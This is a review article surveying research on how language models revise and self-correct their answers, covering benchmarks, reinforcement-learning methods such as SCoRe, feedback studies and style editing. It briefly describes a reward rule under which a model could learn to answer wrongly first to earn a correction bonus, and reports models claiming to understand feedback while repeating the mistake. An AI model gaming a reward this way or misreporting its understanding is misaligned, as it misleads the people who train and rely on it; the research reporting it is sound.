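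These are the best results so far for unaided revision on reasoning tasks, but the prompts may explain some of the gain. On the logic puzzles, the first prompt tells the model to analyse the formula and give values that satisfy every condition. The revision prompt also tells it to check the conditions one by one and explains how. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new information about the task, and this one adds none, but its instructions are better than those in the first prompt. Huang and colleagues had already seen a gain disappear when the first prompt included the better instructions. A stricter test would include the same checking instructions in the first prompt.

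Stav and colleagues also didn't compare revision with sampling several answers. A short program can check a logic puzzle perfectly, so in practice nobody would need the model's own check. The result is more useful for what it suggests about tasks that are easy to check but have no such program.

To see whether ease of checking was the reason, they asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rate all 23 kinds of Extra Hard problem on how easy the answers were to check and how much reasoning the problems needed. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.) Accuracy before revision had almost no correlation with the gain (0.05), so the pattern isn't a side effect of some problems being easier.

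The correlations leave a lot unexplained. Zebra puzzles, in which one works out who lives in which house from a set of clues, gained the most, at 16.2 points, although the raters thought them harder to check than most tasks. Problems about geometric shapes need a lot of reasoning but lost 2.1 points. The pattern was clearest for recommending films and spotting sarcasm, which scored low on both ratings and lost 4.3 and 3.4 points. Averaging over five models also makes the relationship look stronger than it is for most single models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation with ease of checking was only 0.13.

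Claude Haiku 4.5's score in Codenames fell from 0.99 to 0.89 after revision. In this version of the game, the model sees six words and gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three of them and away from the other three. Haiku changed about 99% of its clues, although the revision prompt included an instruction to keep a good clue. Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to this near-total replacement. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved. Haiku's new clues must also have been worse on average than its old ones. The share of changed answers is still worth tracking because it can be measured without knowing which answers are right.

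### Open-ended answers and hidden requirements

Logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions are a small part of what people ask models to revise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *RefineBench* that about 10% of 159,134 requests to ChatGPT asked for some kind of revision. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from Korean universities and law questions from the California bar exam. GPT-4.1 marks each answer using the problem's checklist, which has about ten yes/no questions on average, such as whether an essay identified the main phenomenon in a passage.

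The test covered 34 models over five turns, counting the first answer as turn one. In the unaided version, the model could revise its answer or stop. In the guided version, it was told which checklist items its answer had failed. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every checklist item.

| Model | First answer | Turn five, unaided | Turn five, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
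| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance, and most lost a little. With guidance, many of the strongest models came close to a perfect score. Among open models with at least 70 billion parameters, only DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90 in Lee and colleagues' results, although they write that most did. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama they tested, reached 64.9.

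Under this strict scoring, an answer that goes from satisfying five of ten items to nine still counts as a failure, so the unaided results could hide partial improvement.

To find out why unaided revision did so little, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without telling them which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 75.8 by turn five and Llama 3.1 70B's to 48.2. When models received half of the items, they fixed most of those but struggled with the rest. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make the changes but can't tell what needs changing.

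That is probably part of the explanation, but the checklist may also contain information missing from the question, because the researchers wrote many of its items from model answers. Without the checklist, a model can review its answer carefully and still leave out something the marking scheme requires. The unaided test therefore combines failures of self-correction, where the model misses a mistake, with cases where it lacks the marking scheme.

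This also helps to explain why the two studies from 2026 seem to disagree. A logic puzzle gives the model every requirement, whereas the standards for a good essay are partly hidden. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 13 points from unaided revision on a 2024 mathematics competition but only 0.8 on RefineBench. The type of task isn't a perfect guide, though, since the largest unaided gain they report for any one field was in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points.

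### Small models that know the answer

Small models may struggle even when shown the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, logic and common-sense questions. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer beside its own reasoning and asked it to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer. The model then tried the question again with the hint.

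Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. The models retried just the questions they had got wrong, so revision couldn't turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A second attempt would also have fixed a few answers by luck even without a hint, so the hints themselves probably added less than 4.4 points.

Longer hints went with smaller gains, and many of the long ones repeated themselves or included unrelated statements. Harder questions might lead to both longer hints and more failures, so Igitkhanian and Arakelyan compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand, and the pattern remained. They argue that a model that can't explain its mistake when it knows the answer is unlikely to find the mistake without the answer. Their argument is reasonable for small models, although writing a useful hint without giving away the answer is a separate skill. The results provide little evidence about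 large models.

### Training a model to correct itself

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to revise their answers without help. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems right at its first attempt, but only 41.4% after revising its answers.

The first experiment used the obvious method, training the model to imitate examples of wrong answers followed by right ones. The trained model scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 54.2% on its second. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed the same made the model too cautious. It scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its revisions corrected no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones.

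Training a model to imitate example corrections fails for two reasons. First, the examples contain the old model's mistakes, and the trained model makes different ones. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the mistakes in the examples and worse at correcting its own. Second, a model can do well in training by giving the best first answer it can and then leaving it unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call *behaviour collapse*.

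Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model always practises on its current mistakes, which solves the first problem. To prevent collapse, training has two stages:

1. The model gets a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can't succeed by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
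2. The model gets a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress.

If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is

α × (r₂ − r₁)

where α is a positive number, ideally above 1. A fix earns α, a break costs α, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong earns no bonus.

Under this rule, the model could in principle learn to answer wrongly first and then correct itself. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, which is more than the 2 earned by two right answers if α is above 1. This didn't happen in maths, where first-attempt accuracy rose to 60.0%. In programming, first-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%.

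After training, revision raised accuracy in maths from 60.0% to 64.4%. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of the improvement came from breaking fewer correct answers. The share of all maths answers that revision broke fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it fixed rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Revision broke 30% of the initially correct answers before training and about 2% afterwards, and the share of initially wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%. In programming, the model did learn to fix more, with fixes rising from 7.9% to 15.2% of all answers.

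Kumar and colleagues also trained a model in the usual way, with rewards for a single answer. It scored 61.8% in maths on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's score after two attempts. Revision helped more when combined with voting. Taking the most common of 32 separate answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting with 16 answers and a revision of each, also 32 responses in total, improved it by 10.5 points.

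Among later methods, *S²R* (2025) trains a model to verify answers as well as correct them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) attributes S²R's success to reinforcement learning rather than imitation. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies two-turn training to models that write code to reproduce a chart. This improved first attempts as well as revisions, as SCoRe had in maths.

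However, reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained models that reasoned poorly in Korean and then gave them maths problems with wrong solutions to correct. The training produced neither self-correction nor better reasoning in Korean. All of these methods also need a reliable way to mark answers during training, which is easy for maths and code but much harder for essays.

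### Have reasoning models absorbed the second pass?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and often check it and change their approach. Asking for another revision may add little if they have already corrected themselves. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one reason for Gemini Pro's small gains, though it also had less room to improve than the other models.

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour in RefineBench fits this idea. Its reasoning for the first answer was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". In later turns, its reasoning was 69.7% shorter and mostly confirmed what the model had already written, and its score hardly changed.

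Training can also deliberately build the improvements from a second pass into the first answer. In *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026), a model that scores badly during training reviews its attempt and tries again. It then learns to produce the better answer straight away, so it needs no review when people use it. From this point of view, the collapse that Kumar and colleagues worked to prevent isn't always a failure, because a user who gets a better first answer loses nothing if the model then leaves it unchanged.

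Other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that reasoning already provides all the benefit of revision. If it did, a model that reasoned less should gain more from a second pass. Lee and colleagues varied how long Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned and found that longer reasoning improved its answers at every turn, but that later turns added little however long it reasoned. They also found that the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons first gained 1.4 points from unaided revision, while the version that answers directly lost 1.6.

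Some reasoning models still gain a lot from revision. It raised the accuracy of Phi-4-reasoning-plus by 7.3 points on Zhang's questions about cause and effect. On school maths, revision corrected 27 of the same model's answers but made 31 correct answers wrong. However, a length limit had cut off the model's working on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at the maths questions. A second pass gives the model more room to finish work that was cut off, so a gain doesn't show that it found a mistake. A fairer experiment would give a model a fixed amount of reasoning and compare using all of it before the first answer with saving half for a revision.

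## Telling the reviser what is wrong, and choosing who checks

Even a strong model revises better when it is told what the user disliked. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study of real conversations, the share of issues resolved rose by 19 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 27 for Qwen3-8B when the models were given the user's objection.

The objections came from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. One model picked out messages in which a user repeated a request, pointed out an error or expressed doubt. Gemini 3 Flash then kept the objections that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question, about 48% of them. A request for a vegan recipe after the user got a pasta recipe would be excluded, because the first recipe wasn't wrong.

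The grading slightly favours revisions made by a reviser that was given the user's complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision dealt with that complaint, so a reviser that wasn't given it could fix a different, equally real fault and get no credit.

### What a comment adds

A comment can tell the model that there is an error, what the error is, or how to fix it. To test these separately, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model damage good answers to 500 hard questions, many of them about programming or mathematics. The model swapped a cause with its effect, removed a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts instead deletes every account. The same model wrote three comments on each error in the style of a hurried user. The table shows the percentage of errors that each reviser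 fixed.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The paper's text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7 without a comment and 77.9 with the full one, and doesn't explain the difference.)

Qwen3-8B gained about 32 points in total. Being told that an error existed added 10, being told what it was added 6, and being given the solution added 15. For Gemini 3 Flash, each step added about 3 points. These splits are rough because the researchers tested the two less detailed comments on only 400 examples. Nearly every answer in the test also contained an error, so telling the model that its answer was wrong was almost always accurate. In ordinary use, people sometimes object to correct answers, and a model that accepts objections too easily will make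 those answers worse.

### A judge can miss the fix

Earlier research found that users' comments did little to improve revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this finding to how that research compared the revisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was given two revisions of a real conversation by Gemini 3 Flash, one written with the user's comment and one without, and had to pick the better one. It chose the revision written without the comment in 55.4% of cases and the one written with it in 32.5%.

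Sometimes that choice is reasonable, since both versions may have fixed the problem. But the judge also did badly when only the revision made with the comment had fixed it, choosing that revision in 54.6% of 205 cases with planted errors and 34% of 215 cases from real conversations. The second figure is less reliable, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the grader that decided which real complaints had been resolved. Revisions made without a comment changed style more often and content less often, and the judge seems to have preferred them for their polish.

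The judge may also overlook the same errors as the reviser. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs written by Qwen3-8B, it picked the corrected version 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time if it had needed the comment. Errors that are hard to fix are probably hard for any judge to notice, so this gap doesn't show a weakness peculiar to one model. It is still a good reason to check whether a revision fixed the error before asking which version reads better.

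### When the feedback is perfect and the revision still fails

A model may revise a draft poorly because the comment it received was vague. Jiang, Liu and colleagues ruled this out by having a program report every remaining violation after each draft. Some tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases. Others required particular words in particular places, or combined a set number of sentences with forbidden words or limits on sentence length. If a draft had 108 words and the target was 100, the report would give both numbers, an instruction to cut eight words, and a list of any missing required phrases. The table shows the percentage of the 480 cases of each kind that a model got right within eight revisions.

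| Model | Exact length | Required words | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 15.6 | 43.3 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |

Worse starting drafts don't fully explain why the weaker models failed. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same 240 drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%.

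To test how the models responded to length requests, the researchers kept the texts fixed and varied only the target length. Qwen3 32B tended to cut too much when shortening a text and add too little when lengthening one. A related model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, typically left the word count unchanged for every request tested between removing ten words and adding twenty. Telling a model that a text is eight words too long doesn't enable it to keep count while it rewrites.

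Failing models also got stuck. Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of the failed runs contained an exact repeat of an earlier draft. In 83 runs where Llama 3.1 8B was repeating itself, the researchers deleted all but the current draft and report from the conversation. The next revision broke out of the repetition 42 percentage points more often, but final success rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%. With GLM-4 9B, the same change raised final success by 5 points, to 8.3%.

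Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave five models up to ten rounds of feedback on questions of mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. It was given the right answer, and for some tasks a full solution, but had to explain the mistake without revealing the answer. In their example, Michael has 58 golf balls and loses 23, then 2 more. The model works out that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. GPT-4.1 mini responds that it should subtract the 2 from 35.

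Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers set a target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For four of the tasks, the researchers then used o4-mini to classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 never fixed. It classified between 62.8% and 100% of them as "feedback resistance", the model's failure to use clear, correct feedback.

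Some of this "resistance" may be inability rather than stubbornness. When asked to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of hexadecimal, a number system with sixteen digits, no model scored above 20% even after ten rounds. Pointing out a mistake in such a calculation doesn't make the next attempt much easier.

On multiple-choice questions, however, the models often returned to the same one or two wrong options instead of trying the others. When the researchers drew 25 new answers each round and discarded any that the model had already tried, accuracy improved but stayed below the target.

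Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether confidence explains the failures. They sampled 50 answers to a question, grouped the ones that agreed, and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)

Here p₁, p₂, … are the estimated probabilities of the different answers. If all 50 samples agree, H is 0. If two answers are equally likely, H is 0.69 with natural logarithms. The fix rate was close to zero when H was low and between 0.4 and 0.8 when H was high. This result is partly circular because the samples were taken after the model had received feedback. If the model gives the same wrong answer 50 times after a correction, it counts as confident, but those same samples also show that it failed to fix its answer.

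Asking the model whether it understands the feedback is no use. In more than 95% of cases, the models said they understood it and would update their view, including when their next answer repeated the mistake.

The models in *Feedback Friction* date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest current models follow corrections much better, at least where the requirement is explicit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 almost always satisfied the mechanical rules, and in RefineBench Claude Opus 4.1 fixed nearly everything it was told it had missed. Neither test used the hard science and competition questions, so models may still fail to follow some corrections on those.

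### Errors in the model's own answer

The next issue is whether the model that wrote a text is a worse choice to check it. Tsui measured this with errors planted in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The *self-correction blind spot* compares how often the model still reached the right answer in the two cases:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

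A blind spot of 0% means that the model recovered from its own errors as often as from the user's, and 100% means that it never recovered from its own. On trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of its own, which is a blind spot of 57%. Its blind spot averaged 41.4% over three sets of questions, compared with 64.5% for the open models.

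Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average. On school maths, it raised their accuracy when the error was in their own answer from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the error was the user's. The models could correct most of these mistakes but often didn't without a prompt to go back.

Tsui traces this to training data. Half or more of the examples in common datasets for training chatbots contain no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example written by a reasoning model contains dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of the latter kind cut its blind spot by 76%. Some of that drop came from the model getting worse at correcting the user's errors (from 65.2% to 55.6% on school maths), which also shrinks the ratio. But most of it came from better self-correction, as the model's accuracy when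 the errors were in its own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

Tsui also measured how the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers it computes as it reads, differ between the two positions. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's error raised the correction rate on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect.

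None of this shows that authorship itself causes the blind spot. The model has to interrupt its own answer to correct an error in it, whereas it can correct an error in the user's message at the start of a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from that of authorship. In ordinary revision, the model gets a new turn and a request to look for faults, so the blind spot there is probably smaller than 64.5%.

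### Reviewing in a fresh session

If a model overlooks errors because they are in its own answer, pasting the text into a new conversation should help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 Korean texts by Claude Opus 4.6: Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a calculation of working days that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed the texts under four conditions. The scores are percentages, and F1 combines precision (the share of reported problems that were planted errors) with recall (the share of planted errors found).

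| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, first review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original prompt | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh review was clearly better than only one alternative, a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). Its advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song later withdrew part of that claim after excluding one run of the same-session review, because most of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had saved the results. With that run included, all three differences would have been significant.

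Even the remaining result has problems. Claude wrote its fresh reviews in English and its same-session reviews in Korean, and the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The second reviewer could also see the first review, which may have led it to look for different problems instead of listing the obvious ones again. Starting a new session for a second review takes little effort and is worth doing, but it will probably not help much, since the model missed more than 70% of the errors regardless of the session.

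### Refusing a correction

A model might also recognize that a correction is right but reject it because it prefers its own wording. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, looked for this in 85 drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing only in capitals. For each draft they found a small edit that, according to a program, fixed the violation without breaking another instruction. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation. A model from a different family also judged the edit, but without seeing that conversation.

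The writers rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the outside models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts. The comparison is rough because some of the outside models were much stricter than others. Their rejection rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%, depending on whose drafts they were judging. The writers' rates ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%.

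When writers rejected an edit, they pointed to a flaw in it in 38 of 39 cases. One objected that an edit added the required name to a limerick but ruined the rhyme. The program checked only the explicit instructions, so some of these rejections were probably justified. The experiment used four mid-sized models and simple instructions, and models may well defend their own work more on questions of style or argument.

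These results are compatible because the three experiments set different tasks. Tsui's models had to notice an error that nobody had mentioned, and the position of the error mattered a great deal. Song's reviewer was told to look for errors, and the session made little measurable difference to a first review. In Guey and Bougault's test, the model was given the correction and only had to accept it. A model's trouble with its own text therefore seems to be mostly in noticing mistakes, and an explicit request to check, or a comment from somebody else, removes much of it.

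A model may also be slightly worse at carrying out a correction on its own text. In the word-count tests by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, each of four models had a success rate 1 to 9 points higher on another model's drafts than on its own. The researchers didn't test this difference directly, and the drafts may have differed in other ways.

### Which step needs the largest model

A system that drafts, criticises and rewrites can use a different model for each step. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the size of one model at a time, keeping the other two at the largest size. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion. For each step, the table shows the gap between the best and worst final scores when that step's model changed size, with Qwen3 first and Gemma 3 second.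 The gaps are in percentage points, except in the story task, where they are differences in GPT-4's ratings of how well a new sentence fitted.

| Task | Drafter | Critic | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 8.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 / 25.1 | 8.0 / 6.3 | 23.4 / 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 / 27.6 | 3.9 / 5.8 | 13.4 / 17.5 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 / 37.5 | 4.0 / 5.0 | 50.0 / 17.0 |
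| Completing stories | 2.8 / 2.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.6 / 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in all ten comparisons. With Qwen3, the rewriter's size mattered most on every task, but with Gemma 3, the drafter's size mattered more on three of the five tasks.

Revision by a small model can make a draft worse. When the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the draft and critique, the revised text scored below the draft in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and rewriter size. The researchers read 50 cases in which the smallest rewriter had made a draft worse and the largest had not. In 41 of them, the critique was sound, or at least not misleading, but the smallest rewriter damaged correct parts of the text while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the smallest rewriter followed bad advice that the largest ignored.

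By contrast, using the tiny 0.6-billion-parameter model as critic raised average scores by about 4 to 11 points compared with asking for a rewrite with no critique. In one meeting plan, it identified that a 60-minute meeting should have lasted 75 minutes. The largest critic also found this error, as well as a second meeting outside the person's free time. Part of the benefit may come from simply being told that something is wrong, since even a blunt "wrong" helped in the user-feedback study. A test with random or generic criticism would show how large that part is.

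This seems to conflict with the evidence from Tyen and colleagues that finding the mistake is the hard part, which implies that a better critic should help a great deal. But the larger critics here weren't much better than the smaller ones. On logic puzzles, people judged 70% of the largest critic's comments to be free of misleading advice, compared with 64% of the smallest critic's. The experiment therefore can't show how much a really good critic would help.

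With a limited budget, using the strongest model for drafting and rewriting and a cheap one for criticism therefore makes sense. The money saved is better spent on a source of feedback the models lack, such as a program that checks the meeting times, retrieved evidence, or the person who asked for the text. Yang and colleagues tested only one round of revision with fairly small models, so anyone building such a system should compare each rewrite with its draft and keep the draft if it scores better.

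## Revising for clarity, tone and style

A rewrite that answers a request such as "make this clearer" can't be checked against evidence the way a factual correction can. Two rewrites can both be clearer than the original and still differ in tone, emphasis and detail, so the person asking has to specify what should change and what must stay the same.

### Five reasons for an edit

*Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) introduces IteraTeR, a collection of 31,631 revisions that people made to Wikipedia articles, Wikinews stories and scientific abstracts. Annotators labelled 4,018 individual edits in the collection by purpose.

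| Purpose | Example | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | "made the paper better than before" becomes "improved the paper" | 39.9% |
| Fluency | "markt" becomes "market" | 23.4% |
| Changed meaning | A reported accuracy of 78% becomes 83% | 22.3% |
| Coherence | "therefore" joins two separate sentences | 9.8% |
| Style | Adding or removing "awfully" before "rotten" | 3.2% |

(The remaining edits fitted none of these.)

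*Intention-Adaptive LLM Fine-Tuning for Text Revision Generation* (Liu and Litman, 2026) shows one sentence from the IteraTeR dataset revised for different purposes. The original sentence introduces a new summarization task "requiring expert background knowledge and complex language understanding".

- For fluency, "requiring" becomes "and requires".
- To change the meaning, the last three words become "understanding of complex domain-specific language".

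The second edit narrows the claim from complex language in general to the language of a particular field, though it looks like polishing. A model revising only for style could easily make the same change.

People also find it hard to tell these kinds of edit apart, so "improve the clarity" is a vague instruction even for a careful human editor. At least one of three annotators disagreed with the others on 312 of the 393 coherence edits and 1,023 of the 1,601 clarity edits. Classification schemes differ on whether making a text more concise changes its meaning. Du and colleagues count it as a clarity edit, which is supposed to preserve meaning, but the survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) describes a common scheme that puts removing redundancy among the edits that change meaning.

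### Learning from example edits

In *CoEdIT*, Raheja, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained editing models on about 82,000 pairs of original and edited text from public datasets. They put an instruction, such as "Write this more formally", before each original and varied the wording so the models wouldn't depend on one phrase. They left out edits that add information or update facts.

The smallest CoEdIT model, with 770 million parameters, was competitive on most tasks with much larger general models that had four worked examples in their prompts. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, averaged 27.4 across the tests when given no examples, slightly below the 27.6 scored by leaving the text unchanged. Those general models are now several generations old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

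Even the training pairs didn't always preserve meaning. In one, the original says that forecasters consider a storm surge the most treacherous part of a hurricane. The simplified version leaves out the forecasters, so a reader no longer knows whose judgment it is.

Liu and Litman tried to get more out of a small collection of revisions by first teaching a model about the purposes of edits. Their method, Intention-Tuning, has two stages. The model first learns to name the purpose of an edit from the original and its revision, then learns to write the revision from the original and a purpose. During the first stage, the method identifies the layers (successive steps of the model's computation) that matter most for recognising purposes. It uses this to choose which layers to train in the second stage, and carries over what they have learned.

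Llama 3.1 8B, trained with Intention-Tuning on 3,215 sentences from IteraTeR, averaged 61.4 on three measures of overlap with the human edit. Training all the layers instead gave 61.1, prompting with examples gave 45.3, and copying the original gave 33.6. Training on edits clearly helped, but Intention-Tuning's 0.3-point advantage over training all the layers comes from single runs and could be chance. On school essays, where several purposes mix in one document, Intention-Tuning scored 39.2 and copying scored 38.1.

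The model scored highest on fluency edits (74.7) and lowest on edits that change meaning (45.5), which makes sense because it can't predict what new information an author wants to add. Overlap scores also penalise good edits that differ from the human one. In one case, a person replaced "less than optimal" with "inefficient", and the model replaced it with "suboptimal".

### Rewarding edits a person might make

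For some jobs, there are hardly any example edits to learn from. One is toning down arguments from online debates that contain insults, manipulative appeals to emotion or unintelligible reasoning. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to propose separate edits that an author could accept or reject one by one. An edit counts as human-like if it passes three automatic checks:

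1. Similarity. The new sentence must be close in meaning to the old one, with a threshold that nearly all human edits in IteraTeR would pass.
2. Fluency. The edit must not make the grammar worse.
3. Conformity. The sequence of kept, added, deleted and replaced words must resemble the sequences in human edits.

The reward combines these checks with a classifier's score for how appropriate the whole argument is:

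edit reward = human-like edits / all proposed edits

argument reward = appropriateness after applying only the human-like edits, or 0 if there are none

total reward = 0.5 × argument reward + 0.5 × edit reward

An edit that fails a check can't contribute to the argument reward, so the model isn't rewarded for replacing an angry paragraph with an unrelated polite one.

The table shows results on 225 inappropriate arguments. The first two rows show earlier systems built on Alpaca, an older model. Similarity is the BERTScore between the whole argument before and after all proposed edits.

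| System | Human-like share of edits | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, rewarded for appropriateness only | 0.114 | 72.0% | 0.191 |
| Alpaca, rewarded mostly for similarity | 0.475 | 28.9% | 0.829 |
| Llama, no extra training | 0.543 | 40.4% | 0.707 |
| Llama, rewarded for appropriateness only | 0.316 | 89.8% | 0.326 |
| Llama, full reward | 0.669 | 42.2% | 0.742 |
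| GPT-5, prompted | 0.618 | 61.8% | 0.630 |

Rewarding appropriateness alone led to wholesale rewriting because that score depends only on the finished text. The model can do well by replacing the original argument with a bland one. Giving similarity to the original equal weight didn't fully prevent this in the older systems. One of them replaced "This is no different" with a claim about screening women who run for office.

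The trained model scored 0.669, compared with 0.475 for the best earlier system. Much of that improvement came from starting with a better model, since Llama scored 0.543 before this training. The scores are also partly circular because the same checks were used to train and grade the model. Human raters saw little difference, rating the model's human-likeness 4.42 out of 5 before the training and 4.46 after it.

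### Small edits over eleven rounds

Most of the arguments were still inappropriate after one round, so Ziegenbein and colleagues fed the model its own output for 11 rounds, applying only edits that passed all three checks. The share of appropriate arguments rose from 36.4% to 62.7%, but similarity to the original argument fell from 0.84 to 0.54.

Individual edits still looked fairly safe in the last round, when 84.7% of proposed edits passed the similarity check, down from 91.5% in the first. But each round started from the previous round's output, and nothing limited how far the text could move from the author's original, so many small changes in meaning added up to a large one.

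Human judges nevertheless ranked the version from round 11 first in 82% of cases, compared with 9% for the version from round 1. They were judging overall quality, and an author might have chosen differently if the revisions had changed their argument. Anyone revising a text repeatedly should compare each new version with the author's first draft as well as with the previous one.

### Polishing literary translations

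Translation is a good test of style revision because the source text fixes what the revision should mean. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models translate stories and then revise their translations up to four times. The version published at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, covers six models and seven language pairs, and another version covers nine models.

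The researchers recommend translating a whole document at once and then revising it sentence by sentence, with the full source and translation in view. When models revised a whole document at once, most changed less than 5% of it. GPT-4o changed about 1%, compared with around 20% when it revised sentence by sentence.

Sentence-by-sentence revision is the safest choice but not always the best. It was the only option that never lowered an automatic quality score for any of the nine models, but after four rounds it was clearly the best for only three of them. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gained 8.1 points from revising whole documents and 5.8 from revising sentence by sentence.

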